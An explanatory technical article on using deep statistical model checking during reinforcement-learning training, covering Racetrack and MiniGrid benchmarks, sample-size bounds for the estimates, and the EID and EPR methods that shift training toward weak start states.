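# Statistical model checking inside the training loop of reinforcement-learning agents

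## Why check an agent statistically while it is still learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and over many attempts comes to prefer the actions that bring higher rewards. Statistical model checking is a method from the verification of systems that involve chance. It estimates the probability of an event by simulating a system many times and counting how often the event occurs, and it gives an error margin for the estimate.

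Engineers normally check a system after they finish building it. Since 2021, a group around Timo Gros at Saarland University in Germany has been checking agents during training. They pause training at regular intervals, measure how likely the agent is to succeed from many starting points, and then focus the next stretch of training on the starting points where it does badly. They want an agent that people can trust from every starting point. This may not work, because a neural network that practises one part of a task may get worse at another, and the failures could then move to other starting points.

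### A car on a grid

Much of this work uses Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that AI researchers adopted as a benchmark. The map is a grid on which every cell is free, wall, or part of the goal line. The state consists of four whole numbers, two for the car's position and two for its velocity. In every step the agent picks one of nine actions, each of which adds −1, 0 or 1 to the horizontal velocity and to the vertical velocity. The ground is slippery, so with a fixed probability (the noise) the acceleration fails and the car keeps its old velocity. The car then travels in a straight line to its new cell. A run, or episode, ends in a crash if this line crosses a wall, in success if it crosses the goal line, and otherwise after 100 steps.

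The task is difficult because velocity carries over from step to step. A car that moves four cells per step needs four successful braking actions to stop, and it rolls another six cells even if none of them fail. At 50% noise, the same car rolls sixteen cells on average, so the agent has to start braking well before it gets close to a wall. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) uses this noise level on two of its three maps.

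A task of this form is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over start states, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In the 2023 experiments, each run started at a standstill on a free cell of the map, chosen uniformly at random. Every run can instead begin on a starting line, which makes a large difference to the method.

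The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Here it is a small neural network. In Müller's *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* (2022), a bachelor's thesis from the same university, the network takes in fifteen numbers (position, velocity, and eleven distances to walls and goal), passes them through two layers of 64 neurons each, and outputs nine scores, one per action. The car takes the action with the highest score.

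Training needs a reward. The 2023 experiments gave 100 points for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash, −5 for standing still without accelerating, and nothing otherwise. Müller used −20 for a crash and no penalty for standing still. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.99 in both cases, so a car that reaches the goal in step T without any penalties earns 100 · 0.99ᵀ⁻¹ points, which is 100 for arriving in the first step and about 37 for arriving in the last permitted one. The reward has no term for speed, so a fast drive is worth more than a slow one only because of the discounting.

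### How the network learns

The group's usual training algorithm is deep Q-learning (DQN). The network's nine output scores estimate Q-values, where a Q-value is the return the car can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. While the car drives, the algorithm stores each step in a memory called the replay buffer, as a record of state s, action a, reward r and next state s′. To learn, it draws a random batch of records, because consecutive moments of a drive resemble each other and the usual optimisation methods assume independent samples. For each record, it compares the network's score Q(s, a) with r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward the car received plus the discounted score of the best action in the next state. Both estimate the same return, but the second includes an observed reward and is therefore a little better, so the algorithm adjusts the network's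 weights to shrink the squared difference between them. A slow-moving copy of the network supplies the second estimate, which stops a single bad update from spoiling the next ones. The car also takes random actions to discover new routes, almost always at the beginning of training and about one time in twenty towards the end.

A well-known variant, DQN with prioritized replay (DQNPR), draws a record more often the larger the difference between its two estimates is.

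### Counting successes

The probability that the car reaches the goal from a given cell depends on the policy, so the MDP alone does not determine it. Once the policy is fixed, each state has exactly one action, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain with a definite goal-reaching probability for each state. We can estimate this probability by repeatedly starting the car on the cell, letting the network drive until the run ends, and calculating the share of runs that end at the goal. The other runs include both crashes and runs that never arrived in time, so a goal-reaching probability of 0.8 need not mean that the car crashes in a fifth of its runs.

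Since the estimate comes from a sample, it carries a statement about its possible error. If q is the true probability and q′ the estimate, the number of runs has to be large enough that

P(|q′ − q| > ε) < κ,

where ε is the error margin and κ the error probability. For the goal-reaching probabilities that they reported in 2023, the group used ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05: the chance that an estimate is off by more than one percentage point is below 5%.

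Probabilistic model checking, an exact alternative, builds every state that the policy can reach and computes the probability numerically, with no sampling error. Unlike simulation, it has to store these states, and their number grows very quickly as tasks get larger. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) needed 22 minutes, nearly all of it for building the model, to check an agent that dodges two obstacles on a grid with 15,625 reachable states.

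*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) added a trained neural network to statistical model checking. Existing tools could already simulate an MDP, but they made its choices at random or by a few built-in rules, which are a poor substitute for a trained agent. The paper connected a trained network to modes, the statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset. Whenever the simulation reaches a choice, modes passes the current state to the network and gets an action back, so the method works regardless of how many layers the network has or what happens inside them. The paper used this method, called deep statistical model checking (DSMC), to examine how much risk the network creates, how far it falls short of the best possible policy, and whether further training improves it.

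Much other work on verifying neural networks deals with a single call, with one input and one output, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. DSMC evaluates the whole drive, but it needs a formal model of the task that a computer can execute, a drawback the same review mentions. Such a model is easy to build for Racetrack, but for a real car building it would take most of the effort, and the estimate would be only as accurate as the model.

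Repeating the simulation from every cell produces a heat map of the track. In the example on the project's website, Perspicuous Computing's *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, the probability of reaching the goal is lower on the left of the map, which the researchers read as a sign that more training could improve the network there. Automating that training is a small further step.

### What the average hides

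Ordinary training maximises the average return over all runs, which can hide failures in rare situations. Suppose a map has 400 free cells, eight of which lie in a dead end where the car always crashes. A policy that is perfect everywhere else still reaches the goal in 98% of its runs, so the learning curve, which plots average return over training time, looks good. The dead end also gets little practice, because only one run in fifty starts there. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* gives the example of a child running in front of a car, which is rare but decisive. The group calls this defect a lack of local robustness.

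An MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state, so a policy that maximises the average over all start cells is also optimal from each of them, including the dead end. But training stops at a network that is only nearly optimal on average, and its remaining errors can all be in the same few places. This weakness therefore comes from unfinished learning, and more practice in those places could in principle fix it, provided the network does not forget how to act elsewhere.

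### The reward is not the goal

The other reason for checking during training would remain even if the learning were perfect, because the agent is usually trained on a proxy for what we want. We want a car to reach its goal. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting, would make the average return equal the goal-reaching probability. But training on this reward hardly ever works on large maps, because the agent gets no feedback until it reaches the goal by chance, and before that every action looks equally good. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* that without discounting, the agent has no reason to arrive sooner rather than later, and may put it off or never arrive. Researchers therefore train on a reward that gives earlier signals and correlates with arriving, such as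 the points for goals and crashes above.

Müller compares two drives on the same map to show what can go wrong. Agent A reaches the goal in 29 steps with a return of 75.5, and agent B takes 37 steps with a return of 69.6. Training maximises return, so by that measure A is the better driver. But A drives fast and close to the walls, while B drives slowly down the middle of the track, so the car's owner would choose B.

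Müller attaches no crash rates to the two, but a little arithmetic on the figures gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose B always arrives in 37 steps, and A either arrives in 29 or crashes. With a crash penalty of P points, counted in full, A's average return stays above B's as long as A's crash rate is below

5.9 / (75.5 + P).

With Müller's penalty of 20 points, A can crash in 6% of its runs and still come out ahead. With the 50 points of the 2023 experiments it can crash in nearly 5%. With no penalty at all the figure is about 8%. The penalty matters less than one might expect, because most of what A loses in a crash is the goal reward that it would otherwise have collected. (Later crashes cost a bit less, thanks to the discounting, so the true tolerance is slightly higher.)

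Raising the crash penalty to 1,000 points would cut A's tolerance to about half a percent, but training would then break down in another way. An agent that hasn't yet learned to drive can't explore the map without crashing, and Müller notes that with so large a penalty it is likely to stop driving altogether. The Saarbrücken group saw policies that drove in circles. They had settled on −50 by trying values and keeping the one that worked best for plain DQN, not by judging how bad a crash is.

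The group considered some more sophisticated ways to build a reward. One can add the goal-reaching objective to the proxy, but a single number represents several aims poorly. Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards in a way that can leave the best policy unchanged, is not always possible and takes manual work for each new task. Another method derives the reward automatically from a logical formula for the desired behaviour. The group found that, for "reach the goal without getting stuck in an unsafe state", this method produces the same kind of reward it already had: positive at the goal, negative for a crash, and zero elsewhere.

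DSMC avoids this difficulty because the network keeps learning from the proxy reward, not from the number DSMC produces. We can therefore measure the probability of reaching the goal, of crashing, or of any other property of a run that a formula can express, and use the result to decide where the agent should practise. Müller hopes that the agent will try to raise its return in the difficult places, and that this will likely raise its probability of reaching the goal there too. I expect this to hold where the agent simply drives badly, since a car that learns to leave a dead end improves on both measures. It is less clear that extra practice helps an agent like A, which already drives well by the measure it trains on, because the same reward gives A no incentive to slow down.

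### The second benchmark

The group also used MiniGrid, a widely used library of small navigation tasks. In their 2023 version, the agent has to reach a goal cell while six obstacles move at random, one cell per step. The agent sees the entire grid and faces in one of four directions. It can only turn left, turn right or step forward. Walking into a wall or an obstacle ends the run. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It is again discounted, so training rewards quick arrival directly and safe arrival only indirectly. The hardest places are the cells furthest from the goal and the narrow passages, where an obstacle can be impossible to get around. A 2025 version adds a door that the agent must open to reach the goal.

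### Checking inside the loop

The best-known other approaches to safe reinforcement learning intervene more directly. A shield, for instance, blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state, even during training. But it must be computed beforehand from a model of the task, and it requires a clear division between safe and unsafe states. The Saarbrücken method blocks no actions and computes nothing in advance. It needs only a simulator that can start a run from a chosen state. It gives no guarantee, however, because the agent may not improve in a weak region even with more practice there.

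The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the agent as usual for a while. A beginner does badly everywhere, so an early test would not single out any region.
2. Pause, and use DSMC to estimate how well the current policy does from each of a set of start states. This pause is the evaluation stage.
3. Re-weight the training according to the results, so that weak start states count for more. One can start more episodes there, or replay the stored experience from such episodes more often.
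4. Resume training with the new weights until the next evaluation stage.

In the 2023 Racetrack experiments, the agent first trained for 10,000 episodes. It then went through ten evaluation stages, each followed by another 10,000 episodes of training, for a total of 110,000 training episodes. The evaluation has to be repeated because each set of estimates describes the policy as it was during the pause, and the policy changes as soon as training resumes.

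The simplest use of the estimates is to find the start states from which the agent fails, which is helpful even to someone who only looks at the heat map. The estimates can also guide a curriculum, a deliberate order or mix of training situations, and the Saarbrücken group has put nearly all its effort into this use. A third use is deciding when to stop training. Training usually ends after a fixed number of episodes or when the average return passes some threshold, which brings back the problem with averages. It could instead continue until the probability of reaching the goal from the worst start state is high enough. The 2023 experiments did not try this; the number of episodes was set in advance.

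## How accurate are the estimates, and how many simulated runs do they cost?

The guarantee P(|q′ − q| > ε) < κ depends on n, the number of runs from one start state. Because the goal-reaching probability q is unknown before the test, n must be large enough for the guarantee to hold for every possible q.

### Runs for a single state

In 1959 the statistician Okamoto proved that an estimate from n runs overshoots the true probability by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nε²). Counting failures instead of successes gives the same limit for an estimate that is too low, so the chance of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to κ and solving for n gives the number of runs:

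n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

For κ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40, about 3.69, so a margin of 0.05 takes 738 runs and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. In experiments with RARE, the Saarbrücken group's later method, which tests and restarts from a limited archive of visited states, Gros and colleagues set the margin to 0.05 for the evaluation stages and 0.01 for the final scores.

In this formula, halving the margin quadruples the number of runs, whereas cutting the error probability from 5% to 0.5% raises it only from 738 to 1,199. The formula does not include the size of the task. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, tested the effect of size by drawing one Racetrack map on finer and finer grids, until the MDP had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly rose, but each run got longer and there were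 more cells to test.

Returns need a more general version, Hoeffding's inequality, which covers any outcome between two known limits a and b. It multiplies the number of runs by (b − a)². In the RARE experiments a drive earns between −20 and 100 points, so b − a is 120. The table applies the formula to the margins that Gros and colleagues list, with κ = 0.05 throughout.

| What the runs estimate | Range | Margin in training | Runs | Margin for final scores | Runs |
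|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-reaching probability | 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 738 | 0.01 | 18,445 |
| Return on Racetrack | −20 to 100 | 4 | 1,660 | 1 | 26,560 |
| Return on MiniGrid | −1 to 1 | 0.1 | 738 | 0.01 | 73,778 |

On Racetrack, a stage that scores states by return needs more than twice as many runs as one that scores them by the probability of reaching the goal.

The reward in the 2023 experiments requires even more runs because it includes a 5-point penalty for standing still. A car that idles for 99 steps and then hits a wall ends up with about −334 points, so the range is 434 instead of 120, and a margin of 1 point would take about 347,000 runs per cell. Hardly any trained car behaves like this, but Hoeffding's inequality uses only the limits of the range, not how often runs come near them.

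### The cost of one evaluation stage

The Maze map of Racetrack very probably has 606 cells on which the car can stand. Gros and colleagues put its number of states at 155,136 at most, which is 606 × 256, and the 256 would be the 16 × 16 combinations of horizontal and vertical velocity. Go-Explore, a competing algorithm that also restarts from stored states, may keep at most 606 states on this map, and RARE's archive of 151 states is about a quarter of that. The figures for the other two maps fit the same pattern.

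The 2023 experiments tested every free cell. If their Maze map has the same size, one stage at the fixed bound would take 606 cells × 738 runs = 447,228 test runs. The agent trains for 10,000 episodes between stages, so this is about 45 test runs per training episode. Ten stages would take about 4.5 million test runs, compared with 110,000 training episodes. RARE needs fewer runs because it tests only its 151 archived states and the official start states. Testing the archive takes about 111,000 runs per stage, or 11 per training episode.

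Whether this is a heavy burden depends on what is scarce. If it is arithmetic, the burden is moderate. A test run needs one pass through the network per step. A training step needs many more, because with RARE's settings the algorithm updates the network after every fourth step on a batch of 512 stored records. That makes 128 records per step, each with a pass through the network, a pass through its slow-moving copy and a backward pass to compute the update, so nearly 400 passes in all. By this count, 45 test runs cost about an eighth of one training episode. (Hardware handles large batches more efficiently than single inputs, so the true share is higher.)

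The conclusion reverses if simulator time is scarce, because the agent runs 45 times as many episodes for testing as for practice. Gros and colleagues reported in 2022 that one network call inside their model checker, modes, took between 1 and 4 milliseconds. At 1 millisecond per call and 30 steps per drive, a full stage on the Maze map would take one processor core 3.7 hours. Independent runs are easy to spread over many cores, which helps in a simulation but not with a physical robot.

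*DSMC Evaluation Stages* gave all algorithms the same number of training episodes, "to be as fair as possible", but did not count the test runs towards that number. An agent with evaluation stages thus used far more simulated driving than plain DQN, although it never learned directly from the test drives. A stricter comparison would give DQN the same total budget, in simulator steps or computing time, and let it train for longer. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* leaves the trade-off between the number of regions and the overhead of testing them to future work.

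Training episodes are a poor substitute for separate test runs. Spreading 10,000 episodes over 606 cells leaves about 16 per cell, and the formula above gives a margin of 33 percentage points for a sample that small. The car also takes some random actions while it trains, and its policy changes from one episode to the next, so training results can differ from the current policy's performance. In *PyDSMC*, a paper by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues on a Python tool for deep statistical model checking, ordinary training curves mostly lay outside the 95% confidence intervals of separate tests run at the same points in training. In the paper's single-seed examples, the agent that looked best on the training curve was well below the best that training had produced.

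### Stopping when the estimate settles

All these totals assume that every state gets the full 738 runs. Neither *DSMC Evaluation Stages* nor the RARE paper names the rule that decided when to stop simulating, but there are signs that it required fewer runs. In 2022, Gros and colleagues published a map of the number of runs that modes had used for each cell. The numbers differ from cell to cell, which could not happen under the Okamoto bound. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the user asked for a given margin, modes at the time used a method by Chen for probabilities and one by Chow and Robbins for rewards by default. Both are sequential, meaning that they check the results as they come in and stop once these are precise enough. *DSMC-Tool*, a Python package on PyPI for the same kind of test,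 is also sequential. It simulates 100 runs and, if the confidence interval is still too wide, adds 50 at a time until it is narrow enough.

A sequential rule saves runs because results near 0 or 1 scatter less than results near one half. The usual approximation, which treats the error as normally distributed, gives

n ≈ 1.96² · q(1 − q) / ε²

for κ = 0.05. With a margin of 0.05, a state with a goal-reaching probability of 0.5 needs about 385 runs, one with 0.9 needs about 139, and one with 0.99 only 16. If every cell of the Maze map were at 0.9, a stage would cost about 84,000 runs instead of 447,000.

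So the number of runs needed also changes as the agent learns. Gros and colleagues observed this in 2022 when they tested the same agent after different amounts of training. A barely trained agent crashes almost every time and a well-trained one almost never does, so both need few runs to test, while a half-trained agent needs the most. This is a problem for evaluation stages. They are most useful while the agent is still weak in some regions, but a region where it succeeds about half the time takes the most runs to measure.

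The Chow-Robbins method saves runs, but it achieves its stated error probability only in the limit of ever smaller margins. For any actual margin, it may be wrong more often. Suppose a state has a failure rate of 2%, the margin is 0.01, and the rule checks for the first time after 100 runs. With a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%, none of these runs fails. The sample then shows no variation, so the computed interval has zero width and the rule stops with an estimate of 1.00, which is off by twice the margin. This case alone puts the error probability far above the permitted 5%. The page on DSMC-Tool warns of premature stopping for this reason and recommends a fairly high number of initial runs.

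Budde and colleagues measured how bad this can get for rewards, using a model in which a very large reward occurs with a probability of one in a thousand. They drew 500 runs, computed the textbook 95% interval, and repeated the procedure many times. The interval contained the true average in only about 39% of the attempts, which is the chance of seeing the rare event at least once in 500 runs (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). In the other attempts, the event never appeared in the data.

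Some methods give a real guarantee with fewer runs than Okamoto's bound. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of successes, and the Wilson interval with continuity correction adjusts the normal approximation so that it always errs on the safe side. At a margin of 0.01, they need 9,701 and 9,700 runs in the worst case, a little over half of the 18,445 that Okamoto's bound requires. At 0.05, they need about 400 instead of 738. Budde and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the Okamoto bound for estimating probabilities, and modes now uses the corrected Wilson interval by default. A two-step method can reduce the number of runs further by using part of κ for a rough first estimate, then calculating the sample size for the values of q that remain plausible.

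PyDSMC has methods with and without a guarantee, and uses those without one by default. For an agent on a small MiniGrid task, the ordinary interval took 2,000 runs to estimate the goal-reaching probability, 0.49, to within 2.5 percentage points. The discounted return averaged 0.14, and a method with a guarantee took 249,000 runs to estimate it. The approximate formula suggests that an ordinary interval would have needed roughly 14,000. Most of the runs, however, were needed because the margin was so small, at 2.5% of the return itself, or 0.0035. A relative margin is a poor choice for evaluation stages because it uses the most runs on states with low values. Estimating a goal-reaching probability of 0.05 to within a twentieth of its value takes about 29,000 runs, which is far more precision than anyone needs to see that the car does badly there. As of the PyDSMC paper, the group planned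 to build the tool into the evaluation stages and RARE but had not yet done so.

A rule that errs somewhat too often is probably good enough for steering the training. If a cell's estimate is off by seven points instead of five, the next 10,000 episodes are slightly misallocated, but the next stage measures the cell again. Final scores need a more reliable rule, because nothing corrects them afterwards.

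### One state and all states

The guarantee so far covers one state at a time. With κ = 0.05 and 606 cells, it can hold for each cell even if up to 30 estimates per stage are off by more than the margin. Claiming that the car reaches the goal with a probability of at least 0.8 from every cell requires a stronger guarantee that all 606 estimates are within the margin together.

The simplest way to get one is the union bound. The probability that at least one of m events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they depend on each other. So it suffices to allow each cell an error probability of κ/606:

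n ≥ ln(2 · 606 / 0.05) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 2,020

The number of runs per cell rises by a factor of 2.7, and the stage now costs 1.2 million runs. That is less than one might fear for a promise about 606 cells at once, again because n depends only on the logarithm of the error probability. (Repeating the tests at stage after stage adds more chances of error, which matters if the estimates are to decide when training ends.)

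In practice, 738 runs give a lower error probability than the 5% limit the bound guarantees. For a cell with a true probability of 0.5, the worst case, the estimate has about a 0.7% chance of being off by more than five percentage points. If all 606 cells were at 0.5, about four estimates would be off by that much, and if all were at 0.9, practically none would be. A sequential rule loses this extra accuracy because it stops as soon as it reaches the nominal 5%.

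Picking out the worst cell introduces a subtler error. If the car had a goal-reaching probability of exactly 0.9 from all 606 cells, the estimates after 738 runs per cell would still scatter by about one percentage point, and the lowest would be near 0.87. With 139 runs per cell, it would be near 0.82. The heat map would show a weak spot where none exists, and training would go there. In the same way, reporting the minimum of many noisy estimates makes the worst region look worse than it is. Testing the few lowest cells again with fresh runs and reporting only the second result corrects this and takes few extra runs.

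The estimates also have a source of error besides sampling, because a stage tests only one representative state per region. On Racetrack this adds no error at the start of a run, where a region is a single state, one cell with the car at a standstill. In MiniGrid a region contains every state in which the agent stands on a given cell, whichever way it faces and wherever the six obstacles are. The margin of five points then holds only for the representative, and the rest of the region may be quite different. More runs from the same state do not help. Drawing a new state from the region for each run would be better, since it estimates the average over the region with the same n. The group's heat maps for MiniGrid do this, with any direction and randomly placed obstacles, but an average over a region can hide a bad placement just as the average over the whole map hides a dead end.

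### Failures that are too rare to see

With a margin of five percentage points, a state with a 4% failure rate looks much like one with a 0.1% rate, though the difference is very large for a car.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A state with 738 successes in 738 runs therefore has a failure rate below about 0.4%, a much tighter bound than the general margin of five percentage points. After 100 runs without a failure, the bound is 3%. Showing that a car fails less than once in 10,000 drives from a given cell takes 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 18 million for all 606 cells of the Maze map.

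Evaluation stages help to find dead ends that training rarely visits. A few dozen test runs from a dead end are enough to expose it, because a car that starts there fails often. The tests will mostly miss a rare chance event during an otherwise ordinary drive, such as four failed braking actions in a row. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 738 runs contain at least one failure only about half the time. Even then, the estimate only drops from 1 to about 0.999, which barely changes the training. The child who runs in front of the car could be either kind of danger, depending on whether the child is part of the start state or turns up by chance along the way.

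Estimating a low failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. For example, estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 runs from a single state.

### Cheaper ways to find weak states

Many of the runs are needed only because the tests estimate a state's probability of success, when it would often be enough to know whether that probability is above a threshold such as 0.9. For such questions, Budde and colleagues recommend the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses on either side of the threshold, for instance 0.95 and 0.85. The test keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.95/0.85, about 1.12, after each success and by 0.05/0.15, one third, after each failure. It ends with "above" when the score passes 19 and with "below" when it falls under 1/19, which keeps the chance of either mistake at about 5%. Twenty-seven successes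 in a row are enough for "above", and three failures in a row are enough for "below". If the true probability is between 0.85 and 0.95, the test may give either verdict and needs more runs. Because it doesn't estimate the probability itself, it is better suited to making a decision about a state than to assigning precise weights to 606 states.

On a map as small as Maze, sampling isn't even the cheapest method. Under a fixed policy, each state has two possible successors, one for the case that the acceleration works and one for the case that it fails. If f is the probability of failure, the chance of reaching the goal from s within h steps is

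v_h(s) = (1 − f) · v_{h−1}(s₁) + f · v_{h−1}(s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two successors and a goal state counts as 1 and a crash as 0. A computer can work this out for h = 1, 2, and so on up to 100, and then has the exact answer for all states at once. It needs one network call for each of at most 155,136 states. A sampling stage with 447,000 drives of 30 steps needs about 13 million. General-purpose tools are slower than this sketch suggests (Gross and Spieker's took 22 minutes for a task with a tenth as many states), but for Racetrack the sampling is a convenience. It becomes a necessity with tasks like the MiniGrid map with the door, which has about 30 billion states, or with simulators that come without a formal model.

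When a model is available, importance-driven testing can further reduce the number of network calls. It first computes, without querying the policy, how much the choice of action matters in each state. For example, nearly every action on an open road leads to the goal with about the same probability, but the wrong action in front of a wall causes a crash. The method then queries the network in the states where the choice matters most and holds the policy's actions fixed there. For the remaining states, it computes one result assuming the best possible actions and another assuming the worst. The policy's true safety lies between the two results, which move closer with each query. A state whose pessimistic result is already good enough needs no further testing. The method gives hard bounds for every state, but it has to hold the whole model in memory, which rules it out for larger tasks.

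Statistical model checking can also learn an unknown model from samples, by estimating each transition probability and then analysing the estimated model. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reduces the number of samples this needs by up to a factor of a hundred, by using tighter confidence intervals and leaving out transitions that cannot affect the answer. Its method also uses a union bound to divide the permitted error among all the transitions. In tests that simulate a finished policy from one state after another, the tighter intervals reduce the number of samples only by a factor of about two.

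Importance splitting estimates the probability of rare failures that develop during a run. It divides the path to a failure into stages, for example "the car is too fast to stop before the wall", then "the first braking action has failed", then "the crash". Whenever a run enters the next stage, the simulator saves the state and starts many new runs from there. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. If there are three stages with a probability of one in ten each, 1,000 runs per stage estimate the total probability of one in a thousand with a typical relative error of about 16%. Simple repetition would need about 37,000 complete runs for the same precision. The calculation assumes that all the states in which runs enter a stage are about equally likely to lead to failure, which is only approximately true in real tasks.

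Importance splitting resembles RARE, which also saves states and restarts from them, but RARE does this to train the agent rather than to evaluate it. Gros and colleagues consider a direct comparison difficult because splitting requires prior knowledge of the state space and RARE does not. The simulator they already use, modes, can do importance splitting automatically, so an evaluation stage that looks for rare crashes seems technically feasible.

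A tester can also train a second network to predict failures, using the many and varied failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The tester starts more runs where this network predicts a failure is more likely, then corrects for the imbalance by multiplying each run's result by the ordinary probability of its start state divided by the probability with which the tester chose it. Suppose the agent fails in 0.1% of all runs, and all these failures come from 1% of the start states. If half of the test runs begin in those states, the tester needs about one fiftieth as many runs for the same precision. The correction keeps the estimate right on average, even if the predictor is poor, as long as every start state has some chance of being tested. But after each stretch of training the policy may fail in new places, and a predictor trained on old failures will steer the tests away from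 them.

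## How do the estimates change what the agent trains on?

An evaluation stage produces a score for each group of start states. The Saarbrücken group published two ways of using these scores in 2021 and extended them in 2023. Evaluation-based initial distribution (EID) starts more of the next episodes from states in low-scoring groups. Evaluation-based prioritized replay (EPR) replays stored episodes that began in those states more often, without changing where new episodes start.

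### Regions and their scores

Both methods first divide the start states into non-overlapping regions. On Racetrack, each region is a single start cell. In MiniGrid, each region is a cell combined with every direction and obstacle placement. The methods test only one representative state from each region.

The test gives the region J an evaluation value E(J) from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A goal-reaching probability is already on this scale. An average return is rescaled linearly, so that the lowest possible return becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The score therefore depends on which return is treated as the lowest. With the 2023 rewards, a car that crashes in its first step earns −50 points, so it scores 0 if the scale begins at −50. But the worst possible return is about −334, for a car that idles as long as it can and then crashes. If the scale begins there, the immediate crash scores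 0.65, and a region where the car always crashes looks only moderately weak.

### When the stages take place

Training begins with P warm-up episodes, followed by N evaluation stages with L more episodes after each, so it lasts M = P + N·L episodes. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* sets both P and L to 10,000. With N = 10 on Racetrack this gives the 110,000 episodes mentioned earlier, and with N = 3 on MiniGrid it gives 40,000. The share of random actions falls to its minimum of 5% after about 3,000 episodes, well before the first stage.

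An earlier master's thesis from the same university, Meerkamp's *Deep Statistical Model Refinement* (2020), paused training much more often, testing the agent every 1,000 episodes. On a 12-core machine, one testing stage on the Maze map took about 230 seconds, and the training between two stages took about 40. With 10,000 episodes between stages, testing would take a little over a third of the total time.

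Testing less often leaves the scores outdated. Meerkamp tested an ordinary agent four times, 1,000 episodes apart, and the results for single cells changed so quickly that longer gaps seemed a bad idea. With the 2023 schedule, a cell that recovers after the first 1,000 episodes still gets extra practice for the remaining 9,000. Meerkamp argued that such errors even out over a long training run, because the replay buffer keeps everything and each region's share of it comes to reflect how difficult the region was on average.

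### Starting more often in weak regions

EID starts an episode in region J with probability

p(J) = (1 − E(J) + ε_p) · β(J) / Σ (1 − E(J′) + ε_p) · β(J′),

where the sum runs over all regions. Here β(J) is the original start probability of the region's representative, divided by the total for all representatives, and ε_p is a constant, the priority floor, which the 2023 experiments set to 0.2. Once EID has picked a region, it draws the start state uniformly from it.

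Take three regions with the same β and evaluation values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

| Evaluation value E | Weight 1 − E + 0.2 | Chance of starting there | Chance without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 60% |

If β is the same for all regions, a region gets (1.2 − E) / (1.2 − Ē) times its usual share of starts, where E is its evaluation value and Ē is the average. Regions that score below the average therefore get a larger share than usual, and those above it get a smaller one. A stage during the warm-up would achieve little, because while the average is still 0.1, even a region with a score of 0 gets only 1.09 times its usual share. Once the average reaches 0.9, the same region gets four times its usual share.

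The priority floor limits how much more weight one region can get than another. In EID, a region where the agent always fails has a weight of 1.2 and one where it always succeeds has a weight of 0.2, so the ratio is never more than six to one. In general the limit is (1 + ε_p)/ε_p, which would be 21 for a floor of 0.05. DQN with prioritized replay (DQNPR) has a constant of the same name, but there it was 10⁻⁶, just enough that every record could still be sampled.

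Neither Meerkamp's version nor the 2021 version had a floor in the start probabilities. The earlier example map has 400 free cells, eight of them in a dead end where the car always crashes. If the agent is perfect everywhere else, the formula without a floor starts all of the next 10,000 episodes in the dead end. With the floor, about 1,090 episodes start there, compared with 200 in ordinary training. Each of the other cells still gets about 23 starts, down from 25. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports that the floor made training more stable and prevented catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses skills it had learned.

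A floor also makes the method less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Suppose the car succeeds in 95% of its runs from some cell, and the estimate is off by up to five points. Without the floor, the cell's weight could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10 instead of 0.05, but with the floor it stays between 0.20 and 0.30.

The factor β limits EID in another way. On both benchmarks all start states are equally likely, so β has no effect. But suppose a dangerous start, such as a child already standing in front of the car, occurs in one episode out of a thousand. Even if the agent always fails there and succeeds everywhere else, EID raises the frequency only to about six in a thousand, which may be too few for a situation this important. Giving the agent more practice with rare dangers requires changing β as well.

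### Replaying weak regions more often

EPR keeps the original start distribution and changes which stored records the network learns from. Most records in the replay buffer come from steps far from any start state, so they have no evaluation value of their own. EPR therefore stores with each record the region J in which its episode began, and gives the record the priority

δ = (1 − E(J) + ε_p)^α.

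The chance of drawing a record is proportional to its priority. The exponent α sets how strongly the estimates affect this chance. At 0 all records are equally likely, and at 1 the priorities equal EID's weights. With α = 0.5, the limit of six to one would fall to about 2.4 to one. All priorities are equal before the first stage, and EPR recalculates them for the whole buffer after each stage. This took up to two minutes in Meerkamp's unoptimised implementation. It would be faster to group the records by region, pick a region in proportion to its weight times its number of records, and then draw a record from it at random. A stage on the Maze map would then update only 606 weights.

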